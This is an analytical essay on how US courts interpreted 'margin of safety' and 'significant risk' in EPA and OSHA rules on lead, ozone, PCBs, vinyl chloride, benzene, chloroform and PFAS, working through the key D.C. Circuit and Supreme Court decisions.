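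The association also disputed the figures for anemia and nerve damage. Its experts mostly accepted that hemoglobin begins to fall at about 40 but denied that the fall is harmful. The survey called the literature on nerve damage "somewhat limited and controversial" but found a fairly consistent pattern of impairment from 50 upwards, and one of the industry's experts agreed. Wright acknowledged that both sides had impressive specialists. He said that choosing between them was not a court's job, and that EPA's conclusions could stand even if the record would also have supported different ones.

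The air-to-blood ratio was probably EPA's weakest figure. The association complained that EPA had analyzed each of three studies by a different method, always choosing the method that gave a ratio of about 2. The researchers' own model in the only study of children gave about 1.2 at the relevant concentration. EPA thought that model unreliable in cleaner air and instead used the average over the whole range of concentrations, 1.95. Wright found this explanation not irrational. He added that he would have upheld the ratio even without these calculations, because the survey had reported ratios from 1 to 2, with children at or slightly above the top of that range.

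The association also pointed out that the final rule reached the same numbers as the proposal by different reasoning. The proposal had used 15 because protoporphyrin starts to rise at that level. In the final rule EPA no longer considered that rise harmful, but it used 15 again, this time as the population mean that keeps 99.5 percent of children below 30, and the limit was again 1.5. The association took this as a sign that EPA was determined to keep its original limit, much as Judge Wilkey had complained about the gasoline rule. Wright replied that the industry's own experts had recommended the new statistical method and had used it to calculate their preferred limits. This answers the objection to the method, but it doesn't really explain why the numbers stayed the same.

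Outside scientists reviewed three drafts of the survey before the record reached Wright. They voted 4 to 3 that EPA should start again after the first, found the second inadequate, and approved the third. EPA also considered more than 280 public comments on the survey. Wright returned to this history several times, and it must have made it easier for him to trust conclusions he could not check himself.

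Under the statute's wording, EPA could ignore cost, act without a medical consensus and decide where to put the margin, but whether the figures of 30 and 2 were defensible depended on the evidence. The safe level of 30 might have survived even without the words "margin of safety", because Wright held that the harm found at that level was enough to sustain it. For the same reason, he never had to say why a margin below anemia should start at 30 and not at 35, as the association had asked.

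The clearest use of the margin was the decision to protect 99.5 percent of children instead of a lower share such as 98 percent, a choice no study can settle. But the association did not contest that figure, which some industry comments had used themselves. It also accepted the choice of children as the group to protect and the 12 micrograms attributed to other sources of lead. *Lead Industries* therefore offers little guidance on how large a margin may be, though it establishes that an agency may build one in before anyone has proven harm.

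### The ozone case

A year later the D.C. Circuit applied the same approach to ozone in *American Petroleum Institute v. Costle* (1981). EPA had raised the ozone limit from 0.08 to 0.12 parts per million in 1979. Industry still thought it too strict and complained that EPA had not considered cost, as the Environmental Law Reporter's *D.C. Circuit Upholds NAAQS for Lead and Ozone* recounts. Environmental groups thought it too weak. The court rejected both sides' challenges. EPA had provided the margin for ozone by adjusting the final number, roughly as St. Joe had wanted for lead, so the two cases together approved both methods. They also suggest that the phrase protects an Administrator who loosens a limit about as well as one who tightens it, if the reasons are good enough.

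The Environmental Law Reporter (1981) described the two decisions as firmly settling EPA's authority, but reported that the Reagan administration was proposing to repeal the margin-of-safety provision. Congress left the words in section 109, where they remain.

### A tenth of the old limit

One of the association's procedural complaints in 1980 concerned a study by Herbert Needleman, a Boston physician who had measured lead in children's teeth. He found that children whose blood lead averaged about 35 did worse on many psychological tests than children who averaged about 24. The study reached EPA after the comment period, and the association suspected EPA of secretly relying on it. EPA denied this, and Wright believed the agency. EPA had written only that blood lead below 30 might harm learning, with no more than "a suggestion" to support this.

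Later research found such harm at much lower levels. In the review it began in 2004, EPA considered some 6,000 studies, and the newer ones showed effects on children's thinking at blood lead levels below 10 micrograms per deciliter, according to Judge Rogers's opinion in *Coalition of Battery Recyclers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2010). EPA concluded that scientists no longer recognized any safe level. The 1978 margin, meant to cover unknown risks, had turned out to be far too small. In November 2008, EPA reduced the limit from 1.5 to 0.15 micrograms per cubic meter, averaged over any three consecutive months. Legal Planet's *DC Circuit upholds air pollution standards for lead* (2010) notes that EPA did so under President George W. Bush and on the advice of its scientific advisers.

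EPA could no longer start from a safe amount of lead in the blood, so it started from the number of IQ points that children near a source of lead might lose because of lead in the air. It decided to prevent an average loss of more than two. Each microgram per cubic meter of air now appeared to add 5 to 10 micrograms per deciliter to a child's blood, and EPA used 7. That change alone would have cut the limit under the 1978 formula to about 0.43. Each microgram per deciliter in turn cost about 1.75 IQ points, the median of four studies. The calculation is

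2 ÷ (7 × 1.75) ≈ 0.16

and EPA set the limit slightly lower.

Battery recyclers and the Doe Run Resources Corporation argued that the new limit was stricter than necessary and therefore not "requisite". They pointed out that an IQ test has an error of three or four points, so nobody could detect a two-point loss in one child. Rogers answered that they were confusing the effect on one child with the effect on a population. If scores average 100 with a standard deviation of 15, a two-point drop in the average raises the share of people scoring below 70 from about 2.3 to 3.1 percent, an increase of roughly a third.

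The challengers also wanted EPA to include three more groups of children from the published studies. Rogers accepted EPA's explanation that it left them out because their blood lead levels were further from those of American children today, and lead seems to do more damage per microgram at low levels. The challengers also objected that the link between lead and IQ remained quantitatively uncertain. She replied that EPA had made a reasoned decision and that the margin of safety requires it to "err on the side of caution".

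Here too, the evidence in the record was much of the reason the standard survived. EPA's advisers had called a loss of one to two IQ points highly significant and recommended a limit of 0.20 or less. EPA had picked the less protective end of their range for IQ loss, so it was hard for the industry to portray the resulting limit as excessive. EPA kept the limit at 0.15 when it completed its next review in 2016, and that limit appears to still be in force.

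## What is a margin of safety when no exposure is known to be safe?

Congress seems to have borrowed the phrase "margin of safety" from engineering. Engineers estimate the load that would break a bridge and then build it to carry more. But by 2008 EPA could no longer identify a harmless amount of lead in a child's blood, and scientists had never been able to identify a harmless dose of most substances that cause cancer. Without a known threshold for harm, it is unclear where to set the margin. Taken literally, a duty to keep exposure below the harmless level becomes a duty to allow none of the pollutant. In 1979 EPA said that permitting no emissions of such pollutants would put an end to activities including making steel, refining oil, smelting copper or zinc, and generating electricity from coal or nuclear fuel.

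### Pinfish and PCBs

The D.C. Circuit first addressed this problem in water pollution cases. Section 307(a) of the 1972 water pollution act told EPA to limit toxic discharges to a level that provides "an ample margin of safety", a stronger phrase than the "adequate margin" in section 109 of the Clean Air Act. On November 3, 1978, the court upheld EPA's first limits under this provision in two opinions by Judge Tamm.

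The D.C. Circuit's *Hercules Incorporated v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1978) concerned two pesticides, toxaphene and endrin. EPA had exposed six marine species to toxaphene in water for 96 hours. A concentration of 16 parts per billion killed half the oysters, but only 0.5 killed half the pinfish, a species that other animals eat. EPA estimated what pinfish could tolerate over long periods and set its target for the nation's waters at 0.005 parts per billion, a hundredth of the concentration that had killed half the pinfish. It then worked out how much a factory could discharge.

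Hercules, which made toxaphene, relied on a biologist who had spent six years comparing the creek below its plant with a clean estuary nearby. Toxaphene levels in the creek were 200 to 400 times EPA's target, but he believed its free-swimming animals were unharmed. Judge Tamm let EPA rely on its laboratory tests instead. EPA had built in a margin for other species by starting from the most sensitive one it had tested, but that margin may not have been very generous. One of EPA's experts pointed out that if a hundred species are worth protecting and scientists have tested six, some of the rest are probably more sensitive than pinfish. Tamm asked only whether EPA's number fell within a "zone of reasonableness". The statute also placed the burden of proof on anyone who wanted a looser limit than the one proposed.

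The other opinion concerned PCBs, oily liquids that manufacturers put in electrical equipment because they do not burn. EPA banned their discharge by PCB makers and by manufacturers of electrical equipment. Industry had switched in the early 1970s to PCBs containing less chlorine, which scientists had barely studied, and it argued that EPA could not ban these based on research into the older kind. It proposed limits of 50 and 100 parts per billion for two of the newer mixtures. Tamm (1978) replied in *Environmental Defense Fund v. Environmental Protection Agency* that the "ample margin" wording required EPA to guard against dangers that nobody fully understands yet. EPA could therefore use what was known about one chemical to regulate related ones, and could support a ban with "strongly contested and merely suggestive proof" that the newer PCBs cause cancer.

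These decisions gave EPA broad discretion, but neither required the court to choose between a limit of zero and the survival of an industry. For toxaphene, EPA could work back from a lethal dose to set a limit. EPA did set the limit for PCBs at zero, but by then manufacturers had developed substitutes and Congress had ordered PCBs phased out.

### Vinyl chloride

Vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, causes a rare liver cancer. In 1975 EPA said it knew of no safe concentration of the gas. At the time, section 112 of the Clean Air Act required emission limits for especially hazardous air pollutants to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health". EPA did not want to close the industry to remove a risk "of unknown dimensions", so it decided to require the lowest emissions that the best available equipment could achieve.

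EPA issued the rule in 1976 and expected it to cut emissions by 95 percent. It estimated that without controls the gas would cause somewhere between less than one and 20 cancers a year among the 4.6 million people living near the plants. Over a 70-year life, the high end of that estimate gives an average resident a risk of

20 × 70 ÷ 4,600,000 ≈ 1 in 3,300

before the rule and about 1 in 66,000 after it. EPA published the yearly figures but never said whether the remaining risk was safe.

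The Environmental Defense Fund sued over the rule and settled when EPA agreed to propose tighter limits with zero as the eventual goal. EPA did nothing further for more than seven years and then withdrew the proposal in 1985, citing cost and the lack of better equipment. The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) challenged the withdrawal. A D.C. Circuit panel sided with EPA in *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (1986), but the full court reheard the case and ruled against the agency without dissent.

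Judge Bork (1987) rejected both sides' positions in *Natural Resources Defense Council Inc v. US Environmental Protection Agency*. NRDC argued that if EPA cannot find a harmless level, it must allow no emissions. Bork answered that Congress had considered and dropped a similar rule. The Senate's 1970 bill would have banned emissions of a hazardous pollutant unless a hearing showed that they were harmless, while the final act left the level to the Administrator's judgment. NRDC's reading would also have left the Administrator almost nothing to decide, because every pollutant except mercury that EPA had listed or planned to list under section 112 was a carcinogen with no known threshold. Bork also did not believe that Congress would have shut down much of American industry without any member mentioning it.

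EPA argued that the best available equipment always provides an ample margin of safety if going further would cost grossly more than it is worth. At the hearing, one of the judges asked about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. EPA's lawyer said the Administrator could set the limit at 99 if equipment could do no better and further cuts cost too much. Bork concluded that EPA was basing its limits on feasibility when the statute required it to base them on health.

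Bork divided the Administrator's decision into two steps. The Administrator must first decide what level of emissions is "safe", considering only the risk to health. A safe level can still carry some risk. Bork took this from the Supreme Court's 1980 decision on workplace benzene, in which the Court observed that few people call driving a car or breathing city air unsafe. The Administrator has to judge which risks are "acceptable in the world in which we live", and if no level of emissions is acceptable, the limit is zero. He may then set the limit below the safe level to allow for what scientists do not know, and only at this second step may he consider cost and technology.

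Bork based the separate margin on how scientists estimate small cancer risks. Suppose that 1 in 100 workers who breathe a gas at 100 parts per million develop cancer. A straight line drawn from that result down to zero predicts 1 case in 10,000 people at 1 part per million and 1 in a million at 0.01. Nobody has observed either rate. Bork wrote that such a line shows some risk at every level "because of the rules of arithmetic", and that the true risk at low doses may be quite different. The Administrator may therefore want to reduce a calculated risk further without being sure it exists, and it seems sensible to let him consider what the reduction would cost.

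It is odd that a regulator may consider cost in setting an "ample" margin of safety, when the same court had held in 1980, in a case about lead, that it may not do so in setting an "adequate" one. Bork explained that section 109, which uses "adequate", ties the limit to health criteria, whereas section 112, which uses "ample", named no factors. This is a fair reading of the two sections, though it means that the choice of adjective mattered less than the rest of the wording.

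A harder problem is how anyone can decide that a risk is acceptable without considering what people would give up to avoid it. People accept the risk of driving largely because cars are useful. An Administrator who looks only at health has no obvious reason to set the limit at one level of risk rather than at one ten times lower. Bork left the decision to "expert judgment" and declined to say what evidence would support that judgment. He added in a footnote that EPA need not always follow the two steps. If a statistical method removed enough of the uncertainty, EPA could set a level with an ample margin of safety in one step, but then it could not consider cost at all.

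### One in ten thousand, one in a million

EPA set numerical values for the two steps in a September 1989 rule on benzene emissions from factories and storage tanks. OSHA's workplace benzene limit was a separate rule under a different statute. Benzene was the first carcinogen EPA regulated under the Clean Air Act after the vinyl chloride decision, as Travis (1988) noted while EPA was still choosing a method.

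For the first step, EPA calculated the cancer risk of a hypothetical person who spends 70 years breathing the highest concentration near a plant. It would ordinarily accept a lifetime risk of up to about 1 in 10,000, after considering how many people were exposed and how good the estimates were. For the margin of safety, it would try to bring as many people as possible down to a risk of 1 in a million, taking cost and technology into account. If risk followed the invented straight line above, EPA would ordinarily have to reduce the exposure of the plant's most exposed neighbor to about 1 part per million, whatever the cost. It would then decide, based partly on cost, how much further to reduce it toward 0.01 parts per million.

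The average resident's risk from vinyl chloride would have fallen between these two figures. The most exposed person's risk must have been higher, but EPA had not calculated it in the 1976 findings that Bork quoted. The benchmarks also treat a plant with ten neighbors much like one with ten thousand, unless EPA gives real weight to the number of people. Travis argued for a cutoff that took population size into account.

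The figures did not come from biology, and EPA could have defended others. Their legal strength comes from Congress's 1990 rewrite of section 112, under which EPA had regulated only seven pollutants in twenty years. The new section required controls based on what the best-performing plants achieve, followed within eight years by a review of the remaining risk. For that review, Congress kept the "ample margin of safety" test and preserved EPA's 1989 interpretation by citing the Federal Register page where the benzene rule began.

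Congress also provided that if the most exposed person still faces a lifetime cancer risk of one in a million or more, EPA "shall promulgate standards". In *NRDC v. EPA* (2008), environmental groups argued that those standards must bring the risk below one in a million. EPA had found that emissions from makers of synthetic organic chemicals left some people with a risk of up to about 1 in 10,000, but had kept the existing limits because further cuts would cost a lot and achieve little. The D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's decision. It reasoned that the provision determined when EPA had to issue standards but not what risk they had to achieve, and that the reference to the benzene rule suggested Congress meant EPA to keep using both figures.

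That explicit citation in the statute probably makes the two-step method safer from legal challenge today than Bork's opinion alone would. Bork asked only whether Congress had clearly prohibited EPA from considering cost. Courts after *Loper Bright* would instead look for the best reading of the statute, which the citation supplies.

### A little below the evidence

EPA cannot use the same method for air quality standards, where it may not consider cost at either step, so it needs another reason to set a limit above zero. In practice, it looks for the lowest exposures at which good studies show harm and sets the limit somewhat below them. The margin covers the range between the limit and those exposures, where harm is in doubt. Below the limit, EPA says, the effects are too uncertain for a stricter standard to be "requisite".

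The method depends on the kind of study. For ozone, researchers can have volunteers exercise in a chamber with a known concentration and measure how well they breathe. For long-term exposure to fine particles, they compare death and illness across cities with different particle levels. These comparisons are most informative near the average concentration in their data, so EPA uses those averages as reference points, as it did when it set its 2024 limit for fine particles.

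In *American Trucking Associations v. EPA* (2002), after the Supreme Court had sent the case back in *Whitman*, the D.C. Circuit upheld EPA's 1997 standards, which limited ozone to 0.08 parts per million over eight hours and fine particles to an annual average of 15 micrograms per cubic meter. The challengers complained that EPA had never said how much risk is too much. The court answered that EPA must protect people even from risks it cannot quantify, and need not first identify a perfectly safe level. The court still required EPA to justify choosing 0.08 over 0.07, and EPA gave three reasons: none of its scientific advisers had favored a limit below 0.08, the effects at lower concentrations were less certain and milder, and 0.07 was closer to the peaks that occur naturally.

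EPA lowered the ozone limit to 0.075 parts per million in 2008, although its advisers had unanimously recommended something between 0.060 and 0.070. In *Mississippi v. EPA* (2013), some challengers argued that the new limit was too strict and others that it was too weak. The best evidence showed harm to healthy adults at 0.080, while the evidence at 0.060 came from small experiments with about thirty people. The court let EPA treat the evidence at 0.060 as too limited to rely on. It also found that the advisers had not made clear whether their range reflected the science or their own view of how large the margin should be. EPA needs a good scientific reason to reject its advisers' scientific conclusions, but the size of the margin is a policy choice for the Administrator.

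By 2015 a newer experiment had found both weaker breathing and symptoms such as coughing in healthy adults at 0.072, and EPA lowered the limit to 0.070. EPA's advisers had warned that 0.070 might leave too little margin, and a gap of 0.002 below a level that affects healthy adults looks small for children with asthma. The D.C. Circuit upheld the limit in *Murray Energy v. EPA* (2019), again treating the advisers' warning as advice on policy. In the same decision it sent back the separate ozone standard for protecting plants because EPA had not properly explained its choices.

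The courts that ruled against EPA did so because it had not adequately explained its decisions. In *American Lung Association v. EPA* (1998), the agency had accepted that five-minute bursts of sulfur dioxide can leave people with asthma short of breath and that many thousands of them might experience such bursts each year. But it declined to set a short-term limit, saying that this was not a broad public health problem. The D.C. Circuit found no adequate explanation for that conclusion and ordered EPA to provide one. The court did not require a limit, and EPA did not issue a one-hour standard until 2010.

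*American Farm Bureau Federation v. EPA* (2009) concerned EPA's 2006 decision to keep the annual limit for fine particles at 15 when most of its advisers wanted 13 or 14. The court told EPA to reconsider because the agency had set aside studies of short-term exposure when choosing the annual limit, although it had used such studies to set that limit in 1997, and had given too little reason for discounting evidence of damage to children's lungs. The court left the existing limit in force because canceling it would not have protected anyone. EPA lowered the limit to 12 in 2012, and the D.C. Circuit upheld the new figure in 2014.

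In 2009 the court refused to accept a particle limit only a little weaker than most advisers wanted, but in 2013 it accepted an ozone limit weaker than every adviser wanted. The outcomes differed mostly because EPA gave better reasons in 2013. In both cases that EPA lost, its explanation overlooked people who are especially sensitive to pollution, whom an adequate margin is supposed to protect.

When EPA sets limits just below the levels where studies have found harm, the limits can keep falling. As the air gets cleaner, researchers can study lower concentrations, and if they still find harm, EPA lowers the limit again. The limit for fine particles has gone from 15 to 12 to 9 micrograms per cubic meter, and the limit for ozone from 0.08 to 0.070 parts per million. Industry can fairly complain that this method has no natural end. But EPA cannot lower a limit again until someone has done the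 studies, so the method is far from a gradual ban.

### When EPA's own evidence shows a threshold

Drinking water law handles this problem by separating the health goal from the enforceable limit. For each contaminant, EPA sets the goal at a level that causes no known or anticipated harm and "allows an adequate margin of safety". The goal is not binding, but the enforceable limit must be as close to it as is feasible, taking cost into account. EPA can therefore set a goal of zero for a carcinogen without shutting down a water supply, and it has usually set the goal at zero when it knows of no safe threshold.

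Chloroform was the exception. It forms when the chlorine that kills germs in tap water reacts with organic material. During the 1990s scientists concluded that chloroform probably causes cancer only at doses high enough to damage cells, which implies that low doses are harmless. EPA accepted this and in March 1998 suggested a goal of 300 parts per billion. In December it returned the goal to zero, saying it wanted more discussion and a review by its Science Advisory Board.

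The D.C. Circuit struck down the zero goal in *Chlorine Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2000), in an opinion by Judge Williams. Congress had amended the act in 1996 to require EPA to use the best available, peer-reviewed science, and EPA had already stated its findings from that science. EPA might revise those findings after more review, but until then it could not act against them. In 2006, EPA set a goal of 70 parts per billion.

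The decision doesn't prevent EPA from allowing for doubt about a threshold. EPA could have kept its finding that a threshold existed and set the goal well below the threshold, as it more or less did with 70 parts per billion. But it could not find a threshold and then set a goal that made sense only if there was none. The practical stakes were small, because the enforceable limit on chloroform and related chemicals did not depend on the goal.

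### The PFAS rule

The goal of zero is back before the D.C. Circuit, at least on paper, in the challenge to EPA's 2024 drinking water rule on PFAS, the family of chemicals that includes PFOA and PFOS. EPA set goals of zero and enforceable limits of 4 parts per trillion for those two, according to the law firm Pillsbury. It had classed both as likely human carcinogens and, unlike with chloroform, had found no threshold. The rule also set limits of 10 parts per trillion for three other PFAS and a combined limit for mixtures, called the Hazard Index. A water supplier divides the concentration of each chemical by the level EPA considers safe for it and adds the results, which may not total more than 1. Water with 6 parts per trillion each of two chemicals whose safe level is 10 scores 1.2 and fails, although each chemical alone would pass.

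Water utilities, the National Association of Manufacturers and the chemical company Chemours filed the petitions, according to the brief by the American Water Works Association and Association of Metropolitan Water Agencies (2026). After the change of administration in 2025, EPA continued to defend the limits for PFOA and PFOS but asked the court to cancel the rest. The judges refused in January 2026, writing that the merits were "not so clear as to warrant summary action" (Snider, 2026, *Appeals court rebuffs EPA’s bid to pull back PFAS drinking water limits*). In March they also refused to separate and pause the challenges to the other limits, the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) reported. In May EPA proposed to repeal those limits itself and to give water suppliers until 2031 to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking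 Water*.

The court heard argument on September 18, 2026, mostly about procedure and data. The law requires EPA to decide whether to regulate a contaminant before deciding how, but EPA had proposed both decisions at once. EPA conceded that this was improper for some of the chemicals, but the judges kept asking what harm it had done to the challengers, who had still been able to comment. The judges also seemed unconvinced that EPA must show that a contaminant is present nationwide. The National Law Review's *D.C. Court Hears Arguments on PFAS Drinking Water Limits* (2026) predicts that the limits for PFOA and PFOS will stand and that the others may not. No ruling had appeared by early October.

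## Why did the Supreme Court reject OSHA's benzene limit in the same summer?

Judge Wright upheld EPA's air standard for lead on June 27, 1980. On July 2, the U.S. Supreme Court agreed with the Fifth Circuit, by five votes to four, that a new limit on benzene in workplace air was invalid. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that regulates workplace hazards, had lowered the limit from 10 parts per million to 1.

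Both agencies had acted on incomplete science, and both had statutes that told them to be protective.

| | Clean Air Act, sections 108 and 109 | Occupational Safety and Health Act, sections 3(8) and 6(b)(5) |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | "requisite to protect the public health" | "no employee will suffer material impairment of health" over a working life |
| Allowance for the unknown | "an adequate margin of safety" | no margin, but "the best available evidence" is enough |
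| Who decides | "in the judgment of the Administrator" | the Secretary of Labor, without a similar phrase |
| Cost | not mentioned | "to the extent feasible" |
| Condition for acting | the Administrator must first list the pollutant | a standard must be "reasonably necessary or appropriate to provide safe or healthful employment" |
| Test in court | arbitrary-and-capricious review | substantial-evidence review |

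The decision depended on the phrase in the row about conditions, which comes from the workplace act's definition of a "standard". Justice Stevens (1980), in *Industrial Union Dept., AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute*, thought it noteworthy that OSHA never cited this definition in an explanation of 184 printed pages. The phrase is easy to overlook on a quick reading because the act also promises protection to every employee, which makes it look like the stricter of the two.

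### What OSHA knew, and what it assumed

Benzene is a liquid that evaporates easily. Manufacturers use it to make solvents, pesticides and other chemicals, and gasoline at the time contained up to 2 percent benzene. Long exposure above 25 to 40 parts per million can damage the blood. By 1976, studies of heavily exposed workers had convinced government scientists that benzene also causes leukemia. For example, Turkish shoemakers who breathed 150 to 650 parts per million developed leukemia at about twice the normal rate.

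Nobody had comparable evidence about 10 parts per million, the federal limit since 1971. A government study of two Ohio plants found seven leukemia deaths where 1.4 would have been normal. It at first reported that exposures had mostly been below 15 parts per million, but one plant's air had contained well over 100, and up to 1,000 in places. Dow Chemical found three leukemia deaths among 594 workers, where 0.2 were expected. The three had apparently never been exposed to more than 9 parts per million, but they had probably worked with other suspect chemicals too, and Dow found no leukemia deaths among workers with much higher exposures.

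OSHA filled this gap with a general policy on carcinogens. Once it concluded that a substance causes cancer, it presumed that no exposure is safe unless somebody proved otherwise. It then set the limit at the lowest level that industry could reach without being ruined. When it proposed the benzene rule, it therefore asked the public whether 1 part per million was the lowest feasible limit, and did not ask whether 10 was dangerous. The figure of 1 came from earlier work on vinyl chloride, where it was about the lowest level that simple instruments could detect. A much lower limit might also have required employers to remove benzene that was already in the outdoor air.

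OSHA did not estimate how many workers would die at the old limit. It said the data were too poor for that, though it thought the benefits of the new limit were "likely to be appreciable". An industry witness calculated that exposures at the time would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA rejected his figure, partly because of the poor data and partly because it believed it had to choose the most protective feasible limit whatever the figure was. OSHA estimated that the rule would require $266 million in equipment and around $200 million in first-year operating costs, and would reduce the exposure of about 35,000 people.

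OSHA also made little use of an argument that resembled a margin of safety. Regulators customarily divide the lowest level known to cause harm by 10 to 100. Nobody disputed that benzene could cause blood disorders at 25 to 40 parts per million, and dividing 25 by 10 to 100 gives a limit between 0.25 and 2.5. OSHA mentioned the custom and concluded that the limit should be "substantially less than 10", but it never claimed that the blood disorders justified a limit of 1.

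### From "reasonably necessary" to "significant risk"

Stevens wrote for a plurality, meaning his opinion had the most support on the winning side but not a majority of the Court. Chief Justice Burger and Justice Stewart joined all of it, and Justice Powell joined most of it.

Stevens reasoned that if a standard must be necessary or appropriate to make workplaces safe, OSHA must first find that they are unsafe. He wrote that "safe" does not mean free of risk, the point Judge Bork later borrowed, and that a workplace is unsafe only if it exposes people to a significant risk of harm. OSHA therefore had to find that there was a significant risk at the existing limit of 10 parts per million and that a lower limit would reduce it. Only then would the duty to protect every employee as far as feasible apply.

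He found support in the bill's history. An early version would have protected workers from "any" impairment of health. Senator Dominick asked how anyone could meet that standard in places where mosquitoes bite employees, and the Senate changed "any" to "material".

Stevens also worried about how far OSHA's policy could reach. Government scientists had published a list of 2,415 suspected workplace carcinogens. If evidence from animals or from extreme doses was enough to require the lowest feasible limit, OSHA could impose enormous costs for little or no benefit. He would not assume that Congress had granted such power without clearly saying so, and he added that such a sweeping grant might be unconstitutional.

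OSHA argued that because nobody could measure the risk at low doses, industry should have to prove that a safe level exists. Justice Stevens answered that the party proposing a rule normally has to justify it. Congress had put the burden on manufacturers in the pesticide law but not in the OSHA statute, so OSHA had to show that a significant risk was "at least more likely than not". In *Ethyl*, the D.C. Circuit had refused to make EPA prove that harm was probable. Stevens's test is a little different because it requires the agency to show that a significant risk probably exists, even if the harm itself is unlikely.

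Justice Stevens wrote that the significant-risk test was not a "mathematical straitjacket." A one-in-a-billion chance of dying of cancer from a drink of chlorinated water is plainly not significant, he explained, but a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance that regularly breathing gasoline vapor would be fatal significant. The second risk is a million times the first, and he left OSHA to decide where to draw the line between them, accepting that the decision would rest largely on policy. OSHA needed substantial evidence for the size of the risk, but it could use assumptions that erred toward overprotection as long as "a body of reputable scientific thought" supported them.

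By this measure even the industry's own estimate was not trivial. Two deaths every six years make 15 over a 45-year career, so if the workforce stays at 30,000 the risk to each worker is

2 × (45 ÷ 6) ÷ 30,000 = 1 in 2,000

That is half the risk Stevens thought a reasonable person might consider significant, and 500,000 times the risk he dismissed. OSHA could have used its opponents' figure to make a respectable case for the limit. But it had not found that a risk of this size was significant, and a court judges a rule on the reasons the agency gave.

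Powell did not join the part of the opinion on the burden of proof, which also contains both illustrations. Only three justices therefore supported the best-known passage in the benzene case.

### Two other reasons for the same result

Powell agreed that OSHA must find a significant risk, but he thought it had at least tried to find one. OSHA had written that the hazards of benzene justified the rule's substantial costs, which it could hardly believe unless it also believed the risk was significant. Powell would have let OSHA rely on expert opinion if it had good evidence that no known method could produce a reasonable numerical estimate of the risk. He considered the question close but concluded that OSHA had not supported its findings.

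He also objected that OSHA had declared the costs justified without explaining how it had weighed them. In his view, a standard is neither "reasonably necessary" nor "feasible" if it requires spending wholly out of proportion to the benefit. An industry that spends its resources on one speculative risk has less left for others, so a rule that ignored cost could make workers less safe overall.

Justice Rehnquist provided the fifth vote without accepting the significant-risk test. He doubted that Congress had meant the definition of a standard to limit section 6(b)(5). He objected that section 6(b)(5) required the Secretary to protect everyone if he could and excused him if he could not, without indicating where to stop when no safe level is known. He called the feasibility requirement "a legislative mirage" that each member of Congress could interpret as he liked. Congress had left the hard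 choice between workers' lives and industry's resources to the Secretary, and Rehnquist thought this violated the nondelegation doctrine, the constitutional rule that Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. He would have struck down the provision as it applied to substances with no known or achievable safe level, but no other justice joined him.

### Marshall's dissent

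Justice Marshall, writing for four justices, called the significant-risk requirement a fabrication. His reading of the text seems more natural. Congress routinely puts phrases like "reasonably necessary or appropriate" into regulatory statutes, and the Court had always taken them to mean that a rule must be reasonably related to the statute's purposes. It had never before let such a phrase override a more specific command, but here a general definition was limiting the command that "no employee" should suffer material harm.

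The bill's history also supports Marshall. The definition was already in the bill when senators complained that the bill would require workplaces to be free of all risk. If the definition had limited OSHA to significant risks, somebody would presumably have pointed this out. Instead, Congress responded by adding the word "material" and making clear that OSHA need only do what is feasible.

Stevens replied that the definition must have some content, because the act provides no other criterion for many other safety standards. He also denied that his reading made the command in section 6(b)(5) superfluous, since the command still governs how strict a standard must be once OSHA has found a significant risk. This answers that objection fairly well, but it doesn't show that "reasonably necessary" means "necessary to remove a significant risk".

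Marshall argued that direct evidence about the effects of exposure near 10 parts per million was not available in 1978 and would not be for the foreseeable future. Leukemia can take from two to more than 20 years to appear after exposure, employers had kept few records of past exposures, and most workers had been exposed to such levels only recently. If the Court required a numerical estimate of the risk anyway, OSHA would have to either do nothing or "deceive the public" with a calculation based on arbitrary assumptions. In the meantime, the workers whom Congress had set out to protect would bear the burden of scientific ignorance.

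Stevens answered in a footnote that OSHA had not really tried to make an estimate. It had rejected the industry's estimate partly because it believed that only absolute safety was acceptable, so nobody could tell whether a reasonable estimate was possible. He was right about OSHA's reasoning, but his answer does not help an agency that tries to make an estimate and cannot. Powell's opinion would give such an agency a way to regulate, and Marshall took some comfort in the plurality's hints that it might do the same.

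Marshall suggested that OSHA might be able to issue the same limit again if it reviewed the evidence using conservative assumptions and declared the risk significant, and OSHA later did so. He also expected later courts to abandon the plurality's approach, but they did not.

### What the test demanded afterwards

Judge Wright had to apply the new test within weeks. In 1978 OSHA had cut its limit for lead in workplace air from 200 micrograms per cubic meter to 50, and both unions and industry had sued. Wright's opinion for the D.C. Circuit in *United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC v. F. Ray Marshall* (1981), which the court actually issued in August 1980, upheld most of the rule.

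OSHA could not count the illnesses that each lead limit would cause, just as it could not for benzene. But it had evidence of what lead does at particular blood levels, and a model that predicted workers' blood lead from the lead in the air. OSHA found that most of the early damage becomes significant at around 40 micrograms per 100 grams of blood. The model predicted that 83.7 percent of workers would be above 40 and 22.4 percent above 60 at the old limit, compared with 29.3 percent and 0.5 percent at the new one. Wright held that this evidence proved a significant risk and showed how much the rule would reduce it. OSHA wrote the rule almost two years before the benzene decision, so it cannot have designed the record to fit the test.

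The Lead Industries Association argued, as it had against EPA, that effects visible only in a laboratory are not harm. Wright replied that OSHA may prevent early effects if doing so helps prevent the disease that follows. The D.C. Circuit sent back only the question whether the limit was feasible in some industries.

The Supreme Court settled the question of cost in *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), which concerned cotton dust and the lung disease it causes, byssinosis. OSHA had estimated that about a quarter of workers would have at least mild symptoms at 500 micrograms of dust per cubic meter, and about one in eight at its new limit of 200. The Court held that "feasible" means capable of being done, and that OSHA need not show that a standard's benefits justify its costs, because Congress had already put workers' health first. Stevens joined the four benzene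 dissenters to form the majority. OSHA must therefore prove more than EPA before acting, but once it has found a significant risk, it may set the strictest limit that industry can feasibly meet.

OSHA issued a second benzene rule in 1987. By then researchers had reconstructed the exposures at the Ohio plants, and OSHA estimated that a working lifetime at 10 parts per million would cause about 95 extra leukemia deaths per 1,000 workers, compared with about 10 at 1 part per million. It set the limit at 1 part per million, the same limit the Court had rejected seven years earlier, and that rule is still in force. OSHA's estimate for the old limit of 10 is about 190 times the risk implied by the industry's figure from the 1970s. The two estimates are not quite comparable, because the industry witness used actual exposures, which were often well below the limit. Even so, the gap suggests that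 Marshall had reason to distrust early estimates, and that waiting for a better one may have led to more deaths.

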